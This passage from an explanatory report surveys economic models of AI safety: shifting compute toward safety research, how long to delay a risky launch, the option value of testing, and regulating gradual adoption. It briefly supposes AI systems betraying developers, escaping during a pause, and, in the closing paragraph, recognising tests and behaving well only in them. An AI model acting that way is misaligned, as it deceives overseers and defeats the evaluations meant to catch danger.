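
The choice therefore depends on how much customers gain when the research is finished. Gan values services by their square root, so if customers have a share i of the compute before that point and a share j afterwards, capability research should give up the chips when

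√(j/i) − 1 < 34 percent.

With i at 35.2 percent, the two sources are equally good when j is 63.5 percent. If all the freed chips can serve customers, j is 95 percent and the resources for extra safety should come from serving customers. If none of the chips can, j stays at 45 percent and some of the resources should come from capability research too.

This result is easy to reverse. Once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, it is the better source of chips whatever happens to them later, because losing one percentage point hardly slows it. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that the company is past that point. Capability research also becomes the better source if the value of services levels off faster than the square root, or if the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30 percent of their services. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen,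 2026) gives an example that also takes chips from capability research but cuts its share of compute much further, from 66 percent to 20 percent, with 51 percent serving customers.

In Gan's main case, the timing of safety work matters more than where the compute for it comes from. If the laboratory starts with over a third of its compute in safety and cuts that to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, the risk falls to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Early safety knowledge protects against all later danger, and customers lose less early on because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

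All these figures assume that the danger ends when AI surpasses the best experts, which is the model's most doubtful assumption. If the final level of danger instead persists and declines only as safety research continues, a similar constant rule leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Automation could change the price of safety research more than any grant could. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's research that AI does. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. In one week in July, 6 percent of research compute went to safety and about 12 percent went to AI-driven research and development.

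The strongest evidence on productivity is about capability research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to AI. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

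AI may not speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. An AI can test thousands of ways to raise a benchmark score, but no benchmark measures whether a system would betray its developers. But some kinds of safety work are clearly getting cheaper. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra in the compute paper and to write the simulations. If AI made half of all safety work ten times cheaper and left the rest unchanged, the total cost would fall by 45 percent, and human work would make up about nine tenths of the remaining cost.

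Faster capability research would make AI systems more dangerous if safety research did not keep up. At the rate in Gan's main case, a laboratory that made the same capability progress in 9 months instead of 18 would lose 9 months of safety learning, which would make its final systems about 2.2 times as dangerous. But if AI made safety research more productive over time, it might be better to save compute for later. Gan finds that productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month for waiting to be better than spending early, and that even a threefold rise over the whole period would not be enough.

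### When safety work speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and it helped make chatbots good enough to sell. If research like this brings dangerous AI forward, the lost time can easily cancel a small safety benefit. If every year of waiting would lower the risk by one percentage point, bringing dangerous AI forward by 16 minutes would cancel the whole benefit of a $1 billion project that otherwise only just breaks even.

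In Gan's model, a moderate spillover raises the risk only slightly if the safety share stays fixed. With a constant share close to the one described above, the risk is 58.7 percent with the spillover and about 58 percent without it. A regulator who knew about the spillover could lower the risk to about 53 percent. The spillover means the system is finished sooner, so customers get more services, and the regulator can use that gain to move more chips into safety. This result depends on a regulator who controls a single laboratory. A company free to choose might use the extra speed to build something more powerful, or take more risks because its systems seemed safer.

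### Whether money will outrun people

Giving to AI safety has grown about as much in one year as the workforce did in the three years to 2025. If research output depends equally on money and people, with constant returns to the two together, tripling the money alone raises output by only 73 percent. In September, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, which suggests that large funders have trouble finding enough organisations to support. The call offers up to $200 million or more for a single initiative and describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

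Smaller funders have the opposite problem, with more good proposals than money. One programme described by Manifund had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. Another programme funded eight of more than 100 applicants. The field therefore seems to lack people who can start and run large organisations, and perhaps people who can choose between proposals. The OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named staff working on its AI resilience programme, which Manifund expects to give away $250 million this year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund roughly doubled its planned grants in 2026, and the head of the company that runs its grant process said the process had caused confusion and delays.

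Training and automation could both relieve the shortage. Grants for career changes will take a few years to produce experienced researchers, while funding for AI agents can produce research almost immediately if someone can check the agents' work. The agents also need the same chips that AI companies use for capability research and to serve customers, so a charity funding automated safety research must bid against those companies.

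## How long to wait when safety improves with time

Safety researchers need time as well as money, and launching a powerful AI later gives them more time. Each year of delay makes the launch safer, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime, and the survivors get the AI's benefits later. The simplest models assume that everyone already knows how dangerous the AI is and how quickly it is becoming safer, so waiting reduces the risk but provides no new information about it.

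### The price of another year

Bostrom counts only people alive today, as in the launch-or-never test that gave a cutoff of 97 percent. With m₀ and m₁ again as the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, each survivor can expect another 1/m₁ years of life. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at P₀ and falls at a constant rate k:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−kt).

Suppose the risk has fallen to P and the planner considers waiting a little longer. Per year of waiting, the safer launch adds k × P/m₁ years to each person's life expectancy, and people also live through the wait itself, which adds one more. Against this, each person has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, and so of losing the (1 − P)/m₁ years that it offered. The planner should launch when

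k × P/m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − P)/m₁,

which gives a launch threshold of

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

With Bostrom's values of m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, and with k = 0.1, the threshold is 19.4 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, waiting at first adds 71 years of life expectancy per year of delay and subtracts 17.5, so the planner waits. The gain and loss are both about 28 years when the risk reaches 19.4 percent, which takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years. By then 21 percent of the people alive at the start have died. Even so, waiting raises each person's chance of reaching the long life from 50 to 64 percent.

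Launching somewhat earlier or later than the best date makes little difference. Launching after 5 years or after 15 would give each person a 61 percent chance, only three percentage points below the maximum. Waiting about 28 years would be as bad as launching immediately.

### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

| Rate of safety progress (k) | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
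|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | 31 years |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years | 26 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 16 years |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 6.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 3.7 years |

The planner's wait can be short whether safety progress is slow or fast. When progress is slow, another year reduces the risk so little that the planner accepts a high risk. When it is fast, the planner waits for a much lower risk but reaches it quickly. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest wait is 9.6 years, which occurs when the rate of progress, k, is about 0.08. If k is below 0.024, the planner doesn't wait at all.

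Bostrom cites an earlier and simpler model by Damon Binder, from 2021. Binder's planner wants only to maximise the chance that humanity ends up with a safe superintelligence, and the cost of waiting is the yearly chance δ that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. The best moment to launch is when the probability of success, 1 − P, is growing at exactly the rate δ, or

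P* = δ/(δ + k).

This is Bostrom's rule with m₁ set to zero and extinction in place of ordinary death. The substitution greatly lengthens the wait, because individuals die far more often than species do. If δ is 0.1 percent a year and k is 0.1, Binder's planner waits until the risk falls to 1 percent. That takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50 percent, compared with 9.5 years for Bostrom's planner. From 5 percent it takes 16 years, while Bostrom's planner would launch immediately. A government that cared only about its own survival, and saw a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed, would launch when the risk reached 9 percent.

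### Bostrom's delay tables

Bostrom calculates the best delay for a wide range of starting risks and of rates of progress, which are given here as the percentage by which the risk falls each year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
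| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31 years comes from Bostrom's formula. His own table has 14.3 in that cell, the same number as in the cell beside it, which looks like a slip.)

Most of the delays are under ten years, and they are much shorter at the risks AI researchers usually give in surveys. With a starting risk of 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about nine months. With the mean answer of 16 percent, the longest justified wait is about two and a half years. Justifying a pause of ten years or more requires either a much higher estimate of the risk or a reason to count more than the lives of people alive today.

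### Discounting, better lives and the thousandth year

With a discount rate ρ, the threshold becomes

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k).

A higher ρ lowers the threshold and so lengthens the wait, because it removes most of the value of distant centuries of life but much less of the value of the near-term years that a failed launch would destroy. With a starting risk of 50 percent, raising ρ to 3 percent lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and from zero to 29 years if it falls by only 1 percent a year.

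Some of the discounted delays last several centuries and are better read as "never". With a starting risk of 80 percent that falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best launch date is 612 years away. Everyone whose interests count would be dead by then. The formula still produces such dates because a constant death rate always leaves a few survivors, however long the wait.

If life after launch is also better, by a factor of q, the threshold rises to

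P* = [m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/q]/(m₀ + ρ + k).

Doubling the quality of life after launch cuts the wait in the 50 percent case from 11.3 years to 6.7. Further improvements shorten the wait by less and less. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the planner would still wait more than three years, because the better that life is, the more the planner loses by not surviving to enjoy it.

The effect of discounting can also reverse, so that a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. This happens when q exceeds 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/k. Life after launch needs to be only 24 percent better if k is 0.1, but more than three times as good if k is 0.01.

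Finally, Bostrom assumes that each extra year adds less value than the one before, using an exponent of 0.74 from health economics. This makes the planner more cautious and restores part of the delay. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions, with risk falling 10% a year | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
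| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years count for less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

None of these changes lengthens the wait from years to decades. The planner in the last row still launches with an 18 to 21 percent chance of killing everyone. If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, the planner would launch at a 48 percent risk after starting from 50 percent, and at 58 percent after starting from 80 percent. A reader who sees only the delays could easily assume that the AI is safe at launch.

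### Arriving quickly and pausing briefly

k is unlikely to be constant, because researchers who don't yet have the dangerous system can study only its weaker predecessors. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once that system exists, when researchers could test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. They would soon solve the easiest problems, though, and progress would slow again.

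In Bostrom's schedule, safety work lowers the risk by 5 or 10 percent a year before the system exists. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. A 1.3-year pause that starts when the system exists therefore removes 48 percent of the risk. Extending the pause by five years, at 5 percent a year, removes only 23 percent of what is left.

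The timing of a pause therefore matters more than its length. Six months of work would remove 34 percent of the risk if it came immediately after the system existed, but only 2.5 percent if it came before, when work removes 5 percent a year.

| When the system could be ready | Best pause if today's risk is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
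| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

The table uses the 5 percent rate, along with the discounting, the better life and the diminishing value of extra years from the previous section. Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because safety progress slows at those points. Without the diminishing value of extra years, the launch threshold is about 3 percent during the windfall's first 0.3 years, 12 percent during the following year and 37 percent in the five years after that. An AI that starts with a 50 percent risk is down to 26 percent after 1.3 years. That is too high to launch while safety is still improving quickly and the threshold is 12 percent, but it becomes acceptable when progress slows and the threshold rises to 37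 percent. The brief pause therefore depends as much on the assumption that progress slows as on the windfall.

Bostrom then also lets the planner speed up the system's development. If development would normally take ten years and today's risk is 50 percent, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch risk is 26 percent, compared with 16 percent on the slower path, but far fewer people die waiting. A person alive today has a 72 percent chance of reaching the long life with the faster plan and 64 percent with the slower one.

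The faster plan assumes that the pause would reduce risk just as much without ten years of preparation. But researchers would need tests, tools and trained people during the pause, which those ten years might have produced. If rushing meant that the pause lowered the risk only to 34 percent instead of 26, the faster plan would no longer offer a better chance of survival. Nobody has evidence to rule this out, because nobody has built the system.

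### If death rates change before the launch

The harm done by a pause depends on how many people die during it, and AI systems just short of superintelligence could change that number. Bostrom thinks they are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them in the short run. They could help people make new biological weapons or swarms of autonomous drones, and they could raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a war. New medicines would take longer to affect death rates because they need years of trials.

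His tables cover both directions. These are the best pauses for a system that is ready now, with the slower safety progress.

| Today's risk | Death rate stays the same | Death rate doubles | Falls to 1 in 1,400 a year | Falls to 1 in 1,400, with a 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 7 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
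| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

In the fourth column, ordinary deaths have almost stopped, yet someone facing a 20 percent risk of extinction still waits only 1.3 years. The wait is short because the model assumes life after launch is twice as good, and a 3 percent discount rate makes people impatient for it. Halving the discount rate nearly quadruples the wait. Without the improvement in quality, there would be no benefit left to gain from launching.

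A cure that is expected but not yet available also makes waiting less dangerous. If death rates were sure to fall by 90 percent in five years, waiting 50 years would be about as dangerous as waiting 9.5 years at today's rates.

In Bostrom's model, the finished system does no harm until the planner launches it, but a real one could escape or be stolen during the pause. If that carried a 2.5 percent chance of extinction a year, the effect on people alive today would be the same as a doubled death rate, so the column for a doubled death rate would apply. At a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6.

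### Pauses in Jones's growth model

In Jones's growth model, delay sacrifices growth but no lives. Houlden adds a six-month pause before society switches on an AI that raises growth from 2 to 30 percent a year. The AI carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, which the pause lowers to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The planner then decides again how long to run the AI. Across the cases Houlden tried, the pause changed the total discounted value of the future by between about −0.4 and +3.27 percent. It helped only when the curvature of utility, γ, was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause lowered the hazard to 0.9 percent.

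The curvature of utility matters because it determines how long the planner runs the AI, and therefore how long people benefit from the lower hazard. Under Jones's simple stopping rule, the planner would run this AI for 80 years with log utility but for only five with γ = 2. Cutting the hazard by a tenth lowers the total risk of extinction by nearly four percentage points with log utility and by half a point with γ = 2.

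However, even half a point may be worth a six-month wait. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, the AI adds only about 1.2 percent to the value of the future once ordinary growth is included, so waiting half a year for it reduces that value by only about 0.05 percent. The planner runs the AI for around two and a half years. Lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.95 percent over that time avoids a 0.12 percent chance of losing everything, which is worth more than twice the loss from waiting. The losses that Houlden reports at higher curvature are hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

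Houlden also asked how long the best pause would be if each year of pausing cut the hazard by 10 or 20 percent. The original 2024 table seemed to show that a planner with high curvature should never pause. In August 2025 Houlden announced that the program had been stopping at local optima, pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that were missing from the table.

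Reworking the model with γ = 2 and a hazard that falls at a rate of 0.1 a year shows how long the best pause can be. At a discount rate of 2 percent, it is about 14 years, during which the hazard falls from 1 percent a year to 0.24 percent. The planner then runs the AI for six years instead of two and a half, but the total risk of extinction still drops from 2.4 to 1.5 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the best pause is only two and a half years and improves on an immediate start by less than 0.1 percent.

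A planner in this model can therefore want a longer pause than Bostrom's, even though the AI is far less dangerous. This is because a rich society near its utility ceiling loses little by getting richer later, while a dying person may not live through a delay. If the AI would also cure diseases, people it could have saved would die in each year of the pause, so the best pause would be shorter.

### Does safety improve steadily during a pause?

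All these delays depend on k, the rate at which risk falls, which modellers choose by judgement. Bostrom's multiphase scenarios mostly use 5 or 10 percent a year outside the windfall. Gan guesses that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, a 47 percent fall in one year. In Bostrom's basic model, a planner facing a 75 percent risk would wait 13 years if the risk fell by 10 percent a year, and less than five years if it fell at Gan's rate.

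The rate also depends on continued investment in safety research, as Houlden warns. Suppose funders lost interest during a pause and k fell from 0.1 to 0.05. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait would fall only from 9.5 years to 8.7, but the risk at launch would rise from 19 percent to 32 percent. In this model, most of the benefit of better-funded research comes from making the launch safer rather than earlier.

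Exponential decline also implies that enough patience could remove almost all the risk. If some part of it, f, will never yield to research, the threshold becomes

P* = (m₀ − m₁ + k × f)/(m₀ + k).

With k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, the planner waits 9.5 years if there is no permanent risk, 8.3 years if the permanent risk is 10 percent, and four years if it is 30 percent. In the last case, the total risk at launch is still 43 percent.

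The threshold rule can give the wrong answer when safety progress starts slowly. Suppose the risk stays at 50 percent for three years while researchers build tools, then falls at the usual rate. A planner who looked only at the coming year would see no progress and launch. Waiting through those three years and another 9.5 would give each person a 59 percent chance of the long life, compared with 50 percent if the planner launched at once.

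Safety could also get worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and paperwork could crowd out real safety work. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden once it ended.

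Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. People tend to put off an unpleasant moment each time it arrives. The people in charge might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then others with the same preference would have replaced them.

Suppose, in the basic model, that the system already exists and carries a 50 percent risk, which a 1.3-year pause would lower to 26 percent. If only the life expectancy of people alive today counts, the pause is worthwhile unless it has more than a 31 percent chance of never ending. If the risk starts at 5 percent, a 3.6-month pause lowers it only to 3.5 percent, and even a 1 percent chance that the pause never ends means it isn't worthwhile. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would worry much less about a permanent pause, since people would go on living and having children without superintelligence.

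## The option value of learning before an irreversible step

Delay can also be worthwhile because it brings evidence, a benefit economists first analyzed in decisions about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will later value it undeveloped. A government that waits can still develop the land next year, but it can't restore the land once it has developed it. Arrow and Fisher showed that the government should count this loss of choice as an extra cost of developing now, even if it is indifferent to risk. They called this cost quasi-option value. In the same year Claude Henry found that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average take irreversible steps too readily.

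Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one product a year forever. The product sells for $200 today, and next year its price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building the factory now brings an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. An expected gain is therefore not enough to justify acting today, because acting gives up the chance to decide later.

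### What a test is worth

Suppose that a company has built an AI that is safe with probability 0.85 and dangerous with probability 0.15. Launching a safe system is worth 100, launching a dangerous one costs 400, and the company can't undo a launch. A year's delay takes 5 percent off the value of whatever follows, partly because some people die before they can benefit. Launching now is worth

0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25.

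If a year of work would produce a perfect test, the company could launch only if the system is safe, so waiting would be worth 0.95 × 85 = 80.75. A test that catches half of dangerous systems and never fails a safe one leaves a 7.5 percent chance of launching a dangerous system, so waiting for it is worth 0.95 × (85 − 0.075 × 400) = 52.25.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 25 |
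| Wait a year and learn nothing | 23.75 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of dangerous systems | 52.25 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 80.75 |

The quasi-option value of the perfect test is 57, the difference between a year that settles the question and a year that teaches nothing.

More generally, if the test catches a share c of dangerous systems, waiting a year is worth 0.95 × (25 + 60c). This exceeds 25 when c is above 2.2 percent, so even a very poor test justifies a year's delay in this example. A perfect test would justify waiting up to almost 24 years.

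These results depend on a fairly high chance of danger. If it were below 1.2 percent, the company should launch now rather than wait a year, even for a perfect test. False alarms also make waiting less valuable. If the test that catches half of dangerous systems also failed a fifth of safe ones, waiting for it would be worth 36.1. If it failed more than 35 percent of safe ones, the company would do best to launch even if its system failed the test, so the year would be wasted.

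### When evidence arrives with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy, which can adopt AI one sector at a time. Each sector uses either an old technology, whose output grows at rate g₀, or a new one, whose output grows at a faster rate g. With probability P, the new technology will turn out to be harmful. If it does, a disaster occurs at a random date, with hazard rate h per year. From then on, every sector using the technology suffers damage of d times its output, and each sector that had adopted it has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

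Each year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic, and P falls at the rate h × P × (1 − P). If the old technology would produce Q₀ in a sector and the new one Q, the sector should adopt the new one once

Q − Q₀ > P × h × η × [Q₀/(ρ − g₀) + (d − 1) × Q/(ρ − g)].

The left side is the extra output this year. The right side is the chance that disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by the present value of everything the sector would then lose.

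In their numerical example, P starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half the adopting sectors can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. The two technologies start out equally productive, the old one grows at 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Solving the condition above for each year gives the share of sectors that should have adopted the new technology if no disaster has happened by then.

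| Years from now | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it pulls ahead of the old one more quickly. After about 22 years the order reverses, and the last sectors should wait almost 60 years instead of a little over 40, because damage grows with the technology's power. A permanent loss that grows at rate g has a present value of 1/(ρ − g) times its first year's amount, which is 71 times for the slower technology and 500 for the faster one. The benefits of a safe technology grow just as fast, but delaying adoption by a few years gives up only a small part of them, whereas an irreversible disaster destroys them all.

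This surprising result requires damage greater than the technology's output. If d is below 1, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The result also requires a planner who values every dollar equally however rich people are (γ = 0). With logarithmic utility, losing a given fraction of income hurts as much at any level of wealth, so faster growth would no longer magnify the damage and the result would probably disappear. And because g must stay below the discount rate, the model doesn't apply to the growth rates of 10 or 30 percent that Jones, Growiec and Prettner consider.

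Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. In one example, a company's technology does damage of d times output, but the company bears only √d times output. Full adoption then comes after about 30 years for the slower technology and 40 for the faster one. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need to know the potential damage in each. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first, which matters if the companies that could do the most harm would suffer least from that harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that regulators can improve outcomes by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until P has fallen far enough.

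### When evidence comes only from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this by pointing out that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only when people use AI.

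Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses x, the share of possible uses in which people adopt AI. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if the AI is harmful, damage d as well. If the AI is harmful, the planner discovers this with probability x, so the planner is certain to find out under full adoption and learns nothing if no one adopts it.

If society can withdraw the AI later, the planner should adopt it fully in the first period as long as

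P < (1 + β) × b/(d + β × b),

where β is the discount factor. Without learning, the cutoff would be b/d. With b = 100 and d = 500, a harmful AI costs 400 on balance, as in the test example, and with β = 0.95 the cutoff rises from 20 to 33 percent. At P = 30 percent, the first period loses 50 on average, but the chance to continue with an AI that has proved safe is worth 66.5.

If society can't withdraw the AI, any use that turns out to be harmful has to continue, so the planner may prefer a partial rollout. The table shows the best share to adopt in the first period. It also covers what Gans calls lab learning, in which a test reveals harm without anyone using the AI.

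| How society learns about harm | P = 10% | P = 15% | P = 22% | P = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't learn | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| From use, and it can withdraw the AI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| From use, and it can't withdraw the AI | 100% | 72% | 44% | 0 |
| From a lab test that catches half of harmful systems, and it can withdraw the AI | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| From the same lab test, and it can't withdraw the AI | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

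(These figures come from solving the model's equations directly, because some of the cutoffs printed in the January 2024 manuscript contain slips in the algebra.)

Learning from use therefore favours faster adoption when society can reverse the decision. When it can't, an optimistic planner becomes more cautious, cutting adoption from 100 to 72 percent at P = 15 percent, while a moderately pessimistic planner tries an AI it would otherwise not have used.

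In the newspaper-style article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) argues that lab tests work well for medicines and building materials but can miss how people respond to AI. A social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial may change behaviour once everybody uses it. He therefore recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. He is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and learn from.

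*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles 2026, first circulated in 2023) models a developer who can give an AI to a limited group before releasing it to everyone. The paper leaves open how many people must use the AI before its dangers show. If only a full release is certain to produce information, a trial on a share x of the population produces it with probability x^α. Gans's assumption corresponds to α = 1, where a trial on 1 percent of people has a 1 percent chance of producing information. With α = 0.1, the same trial has a 63 percent chance, so society gets most of the information while exposing few people to the harm.

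Their main concern is that developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose the company in the test example puts the chance of danger at 1 percent, while the regulator puts it at 15 percent. Even if the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would value launching now at 95 and waiting for a perfect test at 94.05, so it would skip the test. By the regulator's estimate, launching now is worth 25 and waiting is worth 80.75. A higher tax on harm could change the company's mind, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the company is to set the tax correctly.

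Guerreiro and colleagues propose direct approval instead. The regulator first decides whether to permit full release or require a limited trial, and after a trial it decides between release and withdrawal. In the model, this achieves the best outcome as judged by the regulator's estimate of the danger, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. A regulator whose estimate is badly wrong will approve or block the wrong systems.

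Financial regulators in more than 50 places already use limited trials of this kind, which they call sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks. Anthropic announced that trial itself, which suggests some developers will test without a regulator requiring it.

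### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Society learns both by using a technology and by waiting, and one may depend on the other. A side effect might appear only after many people have used an AI for several years. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, build a model with both kinds of learning. A company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. It knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't observe any extra information the company has. The company also gives harm less weight relative to gains than society does, either because others bear some of the harm or because the company gets an outsized share of the gains.

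Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, using only its own information, and caps the company at that pace. The cap changes as the regulator learns, and the company may always go more slowly. For example, a regulator might allow a medical AI into 10 percent of hospitals in the first year and 50 percent in the second if no warnings appear. A company whose own records reveal dangerous errors could stop at 5 percent.

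Under the cap, society does at least as well on average as it would with the regulator in direct control, whatever the company knows and however it weighs gains against harms within the model's limits. No other policy has a better worst case. The company is always keener to expand than the regulator, so if it stays below the cap, it has a reason for caution that the regulator would share. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that provides the same guarantee and that the regulator never has grounds to replace later.

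The guarantee is weaker when the regulator knows less. If the regulator knows so little that it would keep the technology at zero, it can guarantee only the outcome society would have had without the technology. The proof also requires the company to lose something when the technology is harmful. A company that profited from a harmful technology would go up to the cap regardless of its private information, so the regulator would learn nothing from its behaviour.

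### Bostrom's periodic safety tests

Bostrom adds tests to the model of pauses in which safety work progresses rapidly once a system exists. The developer doesn't know the system's initial risk of catastrophe, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The developer then revises its estimate of the risk and decides whether to launch or keep working on safety.

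The average risk starts at 50 percent and falls to 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The best plan therefore ties the launch to the test results instead of a fixed date. For a system that is ready now, with the slower rate of safety progress, Bostrom finds that this plan leads to an average wait of 1.4 years if the risk really started at 1 percent, 4.9 years if at 50 percent and 8.9 years if at 99 percent. Without tests, the developer would wait 3.9 years in every case.

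| When the system is ready | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Launch risk without tests | Launch risk with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Now, with faster safety progress | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| In 5 years | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| In 10 years | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.4% |
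| In 20 years | 1.3 years | 11 months | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.3% |

(In the last three rows, the seven risk levels describe today's risk, which falls before the system exists.)

Testing always helps in this model, though sometimes by allowing an earlier launch at a slightly higher risk. The gains are tiny compared with the simple example because the tests are weak and rare. In the first row, the first three tests come after about two months, seven months and 20 months, and the fourth only after six years. A system with a 10 percent risk passes a test nine times out of ten and one with a 20 percent risk eight times out of ten, so a few passes do little to distinguish them. Bostrom warns against reading much into the small percentages, and notes that real tests could also show researchers what to fix. Frequent tests that measured specific dangers would be worth more, but the model doesn't measure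 how much more.

### Blind spots, quiet years and ignored results

In Bostrom's model, each test has an independent chance of catching a dangerous system, so such a system will probably fail sooner or later. But real tests may all miss the same systems. Suppose again that 15 percent of systems are dangerous and that each test catches half of those that remain. A system that passes five tests then has about a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous. But if half of dangerous systems can pass every test, perhaps because they recognise tests and behave well in them, the chance stays above 8 percent however many tests the company runs.

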